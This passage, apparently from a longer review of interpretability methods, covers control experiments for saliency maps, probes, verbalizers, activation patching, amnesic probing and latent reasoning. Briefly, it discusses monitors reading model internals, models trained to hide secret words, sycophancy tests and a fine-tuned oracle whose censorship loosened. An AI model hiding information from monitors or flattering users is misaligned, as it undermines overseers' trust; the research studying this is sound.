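A method that ignores the model and draws fresh random noise each time gets the best possible result on the test, because the covariance between its maps is about zero and they count as completely different. Gradients in deep networks can also be noisy, so noise may explain part of their success on the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients.

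Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation did considerably better than plain gradients, which is the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

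I would therefore use the test to identify methods whose results don't depend on the model on any task tried, but not to rank methods whose results do.

### Control tasks for probes

With probes, the worry is that a flexible enough probe can learn almost anything from a representation that identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model of the time. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "cat" might always be a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They define

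selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

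Selectivity also changed a comparison with an untrained network, which processed ELMo's word embeddings through random layers:

| Representation (linear probe) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But word identities are harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must be relying on something else that ELMo learned.

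The untrained layers in the table reach a selectivity of 20.6, so the property can be decodable, and the probe selective, even when those layers have learned nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a standard check, and takes a high value to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task is due only to the probe. If it were, the same kind of probe would be equally accurate on the control task with every representation, but in the table a linear probe's accuracy ranges from 65.2% to 75.7%. Selectivity therefore depends on both the representation and the probe, and a low value does not show which is responsible.

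Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They would use the most accurate probe available and weaken the representation instead. Their measure, the gain, is

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here T is the tag, R is the representation, and c(R) is a version of R that keeps only the word's identity. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. A fixed embedding for the word reduces it to 0.39 bits and BERT's representation reduces it to 0.23, so the gain from context is 0.16 bits.

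BERT had a positive gain in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although in theory the gain can't be negative, because R contains all the information in c(R). The negative estimate comes from imperfect probes and limited data. An error of 0.13 bits is nearly as large as the English gain, although the English estimate used over five times as much training text.

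*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to choose between probes. Both are still worth doing when interpreting a score, as the ELMo figures show.

Recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe seems likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state comes from. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and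 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Whether a high null score refutes anything

Random networks preserve much of the information in their inputs. Multiplying a list of numbers by a random square matrix is almost always reversible, so different inputs stay different. If a probe can read parts of speech from a BERT with random weights, the information is present there, and one could object that this doesn't weaken the same finding in a trained BERT.

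The objection is right about decodability. Méloux and colleagues reply that what matters is how much the trained model's score exceeds the null. Suppose a probe for sentiment scores 85% on random networks and 88% on the trained one. Sentiment is still decodable at 88% in the trained network, but only the 3-point difference supports the claim that training made it easier to decode.

Training can change a layer a lot while raising a probe's accuracy only slightly, because it can replace the information that made the random network score well with something more useful. For example, a probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on untrained layers, even though it seems to reach that accuracy in a different way.

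The difference is easier to see with a task that depends on word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so the averages of their token embeddings are identical, and a probe on those averages can't tell the phrases apart better than chance. Any success at a later layer must come from processing word order. Random layers may also mix in some information about order, so they are still worth testing.

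### Why passing is a low bar

A random network lacks the mechanism the researcher has in mind, but it also lacks grammar, word associations and everything else that comes from training. If the measure scores higher on the trained model than on a random one, something learned contributes to the score, but the comparison doesn't show what. It may be something that doesn't affect the model's answer. In the earlier toy model, the first number correctly indicates the sentiment of "not great", which few random versions of the model would match, but the answer doesn't depend on that number.

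Beating random networks also doesn't show that a finding applies beyond one training run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single checkpoint, although even high-level findings can change with the random seed used in training. A second model trained from another seed is a harder comparison than any random network, because it has learned the same task. If the second model behaves the same way but lacks what the researcher found in the first, the behaviour does not require it, although the first model may still depend on it.

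## Checking whether the measure only reflects the input

A model computes its representations from the input text and its weights. Randomising the weights shows whether a measure depends on what the model has learned, but much of what a language model learns is how to organise text. It learns that "superb" and "wonderful" are similar, what French looks like and how Victorians wrote. A probe on the trained model will therefore recover facts about a passage more accurately than a probe on a random network, even though anyone could find those facts by reading the passage.

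The input text alone does not reveal what this particular model does with it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this extra information as the accounts that the activations support but the input does not. Only these accounts can give a monitor that looks inside the model an advantage over one that reads the transcript. They include a secret trained into the model but not the sentiment of a film review, which is already evident from the text.

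Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an early form of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Researchers often guess what a neuron stands for by reading the sentences on which it is most active. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for the same neurons with several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and questions from Quora. A neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection and a quite different one in another. The same was true of directions in the representation space.

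Part of the reason is that each collection covers only a small part of the English language. Suppose a neuron responds to both song titles and dates. In a collection of questions about pop music, the ten sentences that activate it most strongly may all contain song titles, while in an encyclopedia they may all contain dates. The neuron would then get two different labels because the text differs, even though the model is the same. Reading the top sentences from several unrelated collections before naming a neuron takes little work and helps prevent this mistake.

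### Three controls

The simplest control is to try to get the same result without the model under study, by keeping the questions, labels and scoring but replacing the model's representations with the input text. For a probe, the baseline might be a classifier that uses only word counts. For a verbalizer, it would be a language model that is given the passage and answers the question itself. Only the part of the measure's score above this text-only baseline could be evidence about the model.

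A weak baseline exaggerates how much a measure adds beyond the input. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, trained probes to predict how hard a programming problem is from a model's representations while it works on the problem. Their text-only baseline used five properties of the problem statement, such as its length and how many numbers it contains. It accounted for about 4% of the variation in difficulty, while the best probes on reasoning models accounted for 22 to 37%. The probes therefore detect more than the length of the question. But an experienced programmer judges difficulty from what a problem asks for, which the baseline could not do, so someone who read the problem well might still predict its difficulty as accurately as the probes.

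Another control keeps the text the same and changes the model. A researcher trains a copy of the model on a new fact and gives both versions the same prompt. A measure that depends only on the text will give the same result for both. The researcher also knows the right answer, because they trained the fact into the copy. The main weakness is that training on one narrow subject can leave unusually strong traces, which are easier to find than those left by ordinary training.

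Sometimes the researcher can't hold the text constant, for instance because a model writes more about some problems than others. The researcher can then estimate how the measure depends on the property that varies, such as length, and study the variation that this property doesn't explain. This is the least reliable of the three controls, because the result depends on which property the researcher adjusts for and on the assumed form of its relationship to the measure.

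None of these controls shows that the model uses what was measured. For example, in a model that decides on loans, a measure may identify which field of the loan application a number comes from without showing whether that field affects the decision.

### The path of a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The representation at a given layer changes with every token the model writes, so the successive representations trace a path. It is tempting to read something into the shape of this path, perhaps that a straight one means purposeful work and a winding one means searching. The main measure in the study by Gjølbye and colleagues is directness, the distance between the two ends of the path divided by the distance travelled:

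D = ‖h_T − h_0‖ / (‖h_1 − h_0‖ + ‖h_2 − h_1‖ + … + ‖h_T − h_(T−1)‖)

Here h_t is the representation at step t, and the bars stand for length. A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that returns to its starting point has a directness of 0.

Longer paths tend to be less direct even when nothing else about them differs. Suppose a path has N steps, each of length 1 and in a random direction. The distance travelled is N. The squared distance between the ends is the sum of the N squared step lengths, which is N, plus terms for pairs of different steps. Those terms average to zero because the steps' directions are unrelated, so the ends are about √N apart. Dividing by the distance travelled gives a directness of about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400.

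A model that wandered at random would look half as direct when it wrote four times as much. Reasoning models write more on harder problems, which makes them look less direct on those problems. In code, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for the reasoning models.

A correlation like this could easily pass the tests with null models. A random network does not write more about harder problems, so it would show no such correlation. Shuffling the difficulty labels would not expose the problem either, because it also breaks the link between difficulty and length. Ecologists who track animals have long known that straightness depends on path length, but Gjølbye and colleagues found that studies of language models had largely ignored this.

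They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. The problems came from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether some combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions), with 500 of each. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it, and recorded representations at five layers after every tenth token. Then, for each model and layer, they fitted

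average directness = β₀ + β₁ log N + residual

where N is now the number of tokens in the model's working. The residual is the part of directness that length does not predict, and they correlated it with difficulty.

Correcting for length can reverse a result. Suppose the fitted line predicts a directness of 0.10 for solutions of 100 tokens and 0.05 for solutions of 400. An easy problem's solution has 100 tokens and a directness of 0.09, while a hard problem's has 400 tokens and a directness of 0.06. The hard problem's path is less direct than the easy one's, but it is 0.01 above the prediction for its length, while the easy problem's path is 0.01 below.

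After the correction, the correlations were as follows.

| Problems | Reasoning models (median) | Baselines (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal of sign in all three domains, from less direct paths on hard problems to more direct ones. In mathematics, the median correlation for the reasoning models was only +0.05, and the baselines stayed negative. The title's claim that reasoning models move differently has clear support only in code, where all six reasoning models had a positive correlation after correction. Two of them, which share a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as their baseline, went from −0.76 to +0.40 and from −0.70 to +0.41, while the baseline stayed near zero. In satisfiability, ordinary models show almost the same pattern as reasoning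 models.

### When length is part of the reasoning

Adjusting for length makes sense if length is only a nuisance, but it can also remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. A model may write more about a hard problem because it tries three approaches instead of one. Its path is then longer and less direct because of the searching that the researcher wanted to capture. The adjusted figure shows only whether hard problems have more direct paths than easy ones among solutions of similar length. The unadjusted figure shows how the path changes with difficulty overall, including the effect of writing more. Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting both.

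The correction can also create a relationship that was not there, which statisticians call collider bias. Suppose difficulty and wandering are unrelated, but both make the model write more. Among solutions of the same length, those to harder problems will then contain less wandering, because difficulty accounts for more of their length. If difficulty and wandering vary equally, length is their sum, and directness is the opposite of wandering, the correlation between difficulty and directness is zero before the correction and about +0.71 after it. Because the two kinds of model adjust their length to difficulty differently, this bias could also produce a gap between them.

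Directness falls as 1/√N in a random walk of N steps, but a model's representations can jump a long way from one token to the next. If each representation were an independent draw from the same cloud of points, the two ends of the path would be about one step apart however long the path was, so directness would be about 1/N, or 0.01 for 100 steps and 0.0025 for 400. Nobody knows in advance which rule a given model follows, if either.

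Gjølbye and colleagues tried four corrections. Replacing log N with 1/√N changed little, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.96. A regression of log directness on log N gave results uncorrelated with the main ones (−0.003), and comparing only problems in the same band of lengths gave negatively correlated results (−0.62). The regression's disagreement is more troubling, because a log-log regression can fit both the random walk and the independent draws. The gap between reasoning models and baselines in code remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. It seems safe to say the gap exists, but the figure of +0.41 depends a good deal on the choice of correction.

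They also measured how much the path's curvature varies from point to point. In reasoning models, the curvature varied less on harder code problems. The corrected correlation between difficulty and variation was −0.52, compared with −0.02 for the baselines. Results for this measure were more consistent across the four corrections, but one correction still reduced the median correlation for reasoning models to −0.02, and the measure still depended somewhat on length after the main correction.

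Comparing a fixed stretch of every solution, such as the first 1,000 tokens, would avoid several of these difficulties, because all the paths would have the same number of steps. Gjølbye and colleagues did something similar when they repeated the analysis on the first 10% of each solution. For code, the corrected correlation was already almost at its final value. But the first 10% of a long solution is longer than that of a short one, so they still had to correct for length.

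The path also depends on the content of the text, not just its length, because a reasoning model takes its own earlier words as input. Three small language models labelled every sentence of the solutions by its function, such as checking a result or changing strategy. In the four models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt statistically accounted for most of the link between difficulty and corrected directness in code. The path may therefore largely reflect the kind of text that models write about hard problems. Researchers could test this by running a baseline model on the reasoning model's solutions and recording the baseline's representations. If the baseline's path showed the same correlation, the text would be enough to produce it, and researchers would not need to suppose that the reasoning model computes differently.

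### Verbalizers and the text behind the numbers

In the tests by Li and colleagues on Llama 3, the text-only baseline scored 0.64, the same as the better of two verbalization methods, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about representations. The other method, Patchscopes, inserts a representation into an unmodified language model, which then completes a prompt about it. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38, even though it produced one output for every layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any output contained the answer.

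Li and colleagues then tested whether the representations contain the input text. They trained a second Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input from layer 15 representations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions using only the reconstructed text. The table compares these results with those from the original text and from LIT at the same layer.

| Question | Original text | LIT | Reconstructed text |
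|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The reconstructed text was practically as good as the original. A verbalizer could therefore get these scores by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge, a process researchers now call text inversion. When the second Llama had only one token's representation to work from, both the reconstructions and the answers were worse. Accuracy on currencies, for example, fell to 0.23.

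This shows that text inversion is possible, not that LIT works that way. LIT did beat both texts on the two questions about athletes. But the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer, which favours a verbalizer trained to be brief over an ordinary model that often introduces its answers first.

### Invented people

In these tests the verbalizer and the target model were copies of the same model, so they contained the same knowledge. To give the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target model on biographies of these people and kept the biographies from the verbalizer. They then gave the target model a prompt that mentioned one of the people by name, and tested whether the verbalizer could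 report a fact about that person from the target model's representations.

In the first version, the attributes suited the names, so a person with a Chinese name was likely to come from China. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model, LIT's score for countries fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the new model had learned. LIT's lead over the baseline in the first version was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that LIT was reading the target model. In a third version, both the names and the attributes were made up, and LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

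A score of zero could mean that the verbalizer doesn't use the representations, or that the representations don't contain the facts. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts. But a model that can answer a question about someone's favourite drink may not represent that drink whenever it processes the person's name. In a follow-up with at most ten possible values per attribute, probes trained directly on the target model's representations were right only 18 to 38% of the time. The zeros are therefore weaker evidence against verbalizers than they seem.

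The reverse test, in which Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model, is harder to explain away. LIT could not have read the facts from the target model, yet it gave the right answer 27% of the time, averaged over the six attributes. When both models had learned such facts, its average was 24%. The two tests are not fully matched, and guessing among ten values explains some of both figures, but these results do not suggest that teaching the target model the facts helped.

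### Newer verbalizers under the same controls

Later verbalizers do somewhat better. *Activation Oracles* repeated the test on a rebuilt version of the shuffled data, with 100 people and a prompt containing only a name. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the fully trained one. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, though the choice of training data made no clear difference there. The open models could state more than 80% of the facts when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Their knowledge may be so closely tied to one way of asking that no method can read it reliably.

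Some of the best evidence comes from models trained to play a version of the game Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word is not in the prompt, so recovering the prompt does not reveal it. An activation oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which three copies of one model each had a different secret word but received the same text. A natural language autoencoder trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each copy, which text inversion cannot explain because the text was identical. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that these autoencoders can work on lightly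 fine-tuned copies of a model without retraining, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model.

Verbalizers have had more trouble with differences that arise during a conversation than with a secret word that researchers trained into the model. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's working for both versions. Given only the representations of a phrase, the oracle gave the same answer for the complete and the incomplete problem in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was. The model may not have been keeping track of the missing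 measurement while it wrote those words, and a probe trained on the same representations would help to settle whether it was.

The oracle was also asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. When the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text were excluded, about 5% remained. So the answers carried a little signal beyond the text.

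Another control needs only one extra run, in which the oracle gets the question but no representations. Chinese models such as Qwen avoid certain political subjects, and an oracle made by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen seemed able to bring out what Qwen was withholding. Without any representations, though, the oracle sometimes revealed more about Tiananmen Square and Falun Gong than it did with them. Fine-tuning had apparently loosened the oracle's own censorship, so its answers were not evidence of what the target model was thinking.

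The oracle detected a change in a model's representations that barely affected the model's text. Jakkli and colleagues pushed the representations towards the concept of a pirate, but so slightly that a language model reading the output detected nothing unusual.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results came from how people ran the tests. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (giving the answer the user seems to want), the original oracle was right only half the time. It still gave "Yes" more weight relative to "No" in the sycophantic cases, and a score based on that relative weight was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Jakkli and colleagues had already used this kind of score in their own sycophancy test and got 0.60, but from only 20 prompts. When asked why a model was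 about to change course, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from a single token's representation and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens, which was higher than Qwen's score from reading the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training to discourage text inversion. They had a language model cut a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the representations of that part. With this and several other changes, the chance-adjusted score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They still call the gain in capability marginal, and say reading the chain of thought is often just as informative.

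Natural language autoencoders have the same problem, because a verbalizer that repeated the input would make the representation easy to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of whether the descriptions are informative. They therefore use the tests to compare autoencoders with one another, not to show that autoencoders reveal anything beyond the text.

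Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model represents but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. They worded each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read a few descriptions of its own representations than when it read the text.

Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The right baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that Qwen represents an author's native language without being able to report it, Qwen is the right baseline, and the result supports the claim. However, the verbalizer may be recovering the text and describing its style in terms that are easier for a small model to classify. An auditor who wants to know the author's native language and can use Opus 4.8 would do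 better to have it read the text.

Auditors more often want to know why a model behaved as it did, which is not written in the text. *Would this change your answer?* suggests why internal tools did not help agents predict the effect of changing a prompt. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly connected the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the change made a difference. The agents had to guess the causes from which concepts appeared near which words.

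## Intervening to see whether the model uses what was measured

Anyone who can run a model can test whether the measured part affects the output by changing that part during a run and watching the output. In the earlier toy model, this test shows that the answer depends on the third number, not the first. Without such a test, an agent that reads descriptions of a model's representations has to guess at causes.

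Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A researcher has to choose which ones to change, what to put in their place and how to measure the effect, and each choice can alter the result.

### Removing a component

Ablation overwrites a component's output with a fixed value. Zero is the simplest value, but it isn't always neutral. Suppose a component's output always lies between 9 and 11, and the later layers have adapted to this. Setting it to 0 may break the model even if the difference between 9 and 11 has no effect on the model's behaviour. Mean ablation instead sets the output to its average over a collection of texts. In this example the average is about 10, so mean ablation removes only the variation.

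Both versions of ablation remove everything the component carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". To answer "Rome", the model has to detect that the text is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation will identify a component that matters for any of these, but it will not show which one.

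### Swapping in a value from another run

Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher chooses what differs between two prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt and the researcher stores the output of each component. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt. The patched run repeats the second prompt, but replaces one component's output with the value stored from the clean run. The researcher measures how far this moves the model's output back towards that of the clean run, then does the same for the other components. Tigges and colleagues used this method on sentences about films.

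The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Pairing the English sentence with "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates components that track the language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates components that select which fact to recall. The experiment cannot detect components that do the same thing in both runs, even if they are important.

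A common way to score a patch is

recovery = 1 − (error of the patched run / error of the corrupted run)

The error is how far a run's output is from the clean run's output. A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the clean output, 0 means it left the error unchanged, and a negative value means it increased the error. A common measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is the token's probability in the clean run and q is its probability in the other run. Here is an invented example with only two possible tokens.

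| Run | "Rome" | "Paris" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.758 |
| Patched | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.226 |

The patched run's error is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226, so the recovery is 1 − 0.226/1.758 = 0.87. But the probability of "Rome" rose by only 0.5 out of a possible 0.8, which is a recovery of 0.63. The Kullback–Leibler divergence rises steeply as the model becomes confident in a wrong answer, so a patch that only makes the model less sure of "Paris" removes most of the error. Recoveries can be compared only if they use the same measure of error.

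The direction of the copying also matters. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. In a corrupted run with random words, restoring the head alone does not bring back the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head in a clean run removes the answer. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings it back, but corrupting one has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That can be wrong, because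 restoring the head in the Nobel example leaves the output unchanged even though the head carries information the model needs.

Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize" completely, because its clean value already reflects everything the head did. Similarly, patching the whole final-layer representation at the last position always gives a recovery of 1. High recovery late in the network therefore shows that the information has reached that point, but doesn't show where the model computed it.

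Researchers usually patch components one at a time and then combine the effects into an account of a whole circuit. Suppose that replacing head B's output lowers the score of the right answer by 0.5. Using that number in the wider account means assuming that B would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head, A, had changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines what single patches cannot determine in an idealised case where each head's output depends linearly on earlier ones and the score can be any cubic function of the heads' outputs. Single patches leave 3 of the function's 10 coefficients undetermined when there are two heads, and 40 of 56 when there are five.

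The remedy is to change A and then score the model twice more, once with B held at its clean output and once with B replaced. If the difference between the two scores is still about 0.5, changing A has not altered B's effect. Kadu and colleagues tried this on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. The assumption held well in this circuit, but they call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

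### Erasing a property

A probe usually finds a property spread over many numbers, so there is no single component to ablate. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erases the property from the representation and lets the model continue without it. If w is the list of weights of a linear probe and h is the representation, the erased version is

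h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the toy model, the sentiment probe has weights (1, 0, 0), so the list for "not great", (−1, 0, 1), becomes (0, 0, 1). The answer is still "positive", as it should be for a property that the model doesn't use.

One round of removal is rarely enough in a real model, because other directions also carry the property. Elazar and colleagues train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's final representations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Accuracy was about 94% before any removal, because the words were visible in the input.

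| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
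| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column controls for general damage, since removing any directions might hurt the model. Part of speech clearly passes, because erasing the 12 tags lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by about 4. The result for grammatical role is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-number representations does almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, the two figures for grammatical role were identical.

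A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, yet erasing them does not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still use them in earlier layers, so the finding applies only after the layer where they were erased. They also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, but six properties are too few to establish that.

Another of their controls gives the erased labels back to the model and retrains the part of the model that comes after the erasure. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels can explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had also removed other information.

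*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found the original procedure too imprecise. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model's performance more than removing the directions the probes had found. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, that result gives no evidence that the model uses the property. Two newer methods avoided this problem. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the average representations of the classes, and LEACE makes the smallest change that stops every linear probe from detecting the property. All of these methods target linear probes, so the model may still recover the property in some other way.

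### Thoughts that nobody can read

Before it answers, a latent reasoning model feeds its final-layer representation back in several times as if it were the next word, instead of writing out a chain of thought. Researchers call these representations latent thoughts. They contain no text for a monitor to read, so people are strongly tempted to look for readable patterns in them.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested two patterns that earlier work had presented as evidence of reasoning. The tests used versions of GPT-2 small trained by two methods, Coconut and CODI. Coconut replaces the written steps of a solution with latent thoughts in stages during training. CODI trains the model to compress written solutions into latent thoughts.

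Coconut showed the search-like pattern on puzzles that chain together statements of the form "every A is a B". Its developers interrupted the model after each thought and looked at the probabilities it gave to the possible next links. The model at first spread probability over several candidates, then later concentrated it on one that led to the goal. The developers interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all branches to one depth before going deeper. CODI showed the scratchpad-like pattern on school arithmetic. When researchers passed its thoughts through the model's output layer, the resulting tokens often matched intermediate results of the correct solution.

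Aswal and colleagues compared these models with others that had learned the same tasks, which is a stricter test than comparing them with models that have random weights. The pause model went through Coconut's training stages but received fixed, learned placeholders instead of feedback from its own representations. Perturbed Coconut kept the feedback, but 30% of its training steps came from the wrong stage. They also included GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning in words.

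The search pattern also appeared without feedback. In Coconut, the most probable candidate was correct in 64% of puzzles before the first thought and in 93% after the fourth. In the pause model, a control without feedback, the figure rose from 65% to 97%. In perturbed Coconut, a control with feedback, it fell from 91% to 71%. The pattern seems to depend on the order of training, and it is not evidence that feedback carries out a search.

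The scratchpad result is slightly less clear. Thoughts matched an intermediate result 62% of the time in the pause model and 42% in CODI. Even the model trained only on written reasoning reached 28% when forced to produce thoughts. CODI alternated between matches and other tokens far more sharply than any control, with match rates of 75%, 0.5%, 73% and 0.4% at its first four positions. But this alternation disappeared when Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama model of about a billion parameters.

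They then removed the thoughts altogether and had the models answer without them.

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts | Thoughts matching a result (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% | 45% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% | 42% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 62% |
| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 42% |

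Coconut solves only one fewer of the 500 puzzles after the intervention, so it doesn't need the thoughts that its developers interpreted as a search. In arithmetic, it loses 28 points. The readable patterns predict these losses poorly, since the pause model has the most readable thoughts in arithmetic but loses only 5 points.

Perturbed Coconut does better at arithmetic without its thoughts. One possible reason is that it went back to writing its steps in words, because its mixed training kept returning to the early stages, where the model does this. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. If this explanation is right, part of Coconut's 28-point drop may come from a lack of recent practice at answering without thoughts, and the drop would overstate how much the thoughts normally contribute.

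### Why use comes in degrees

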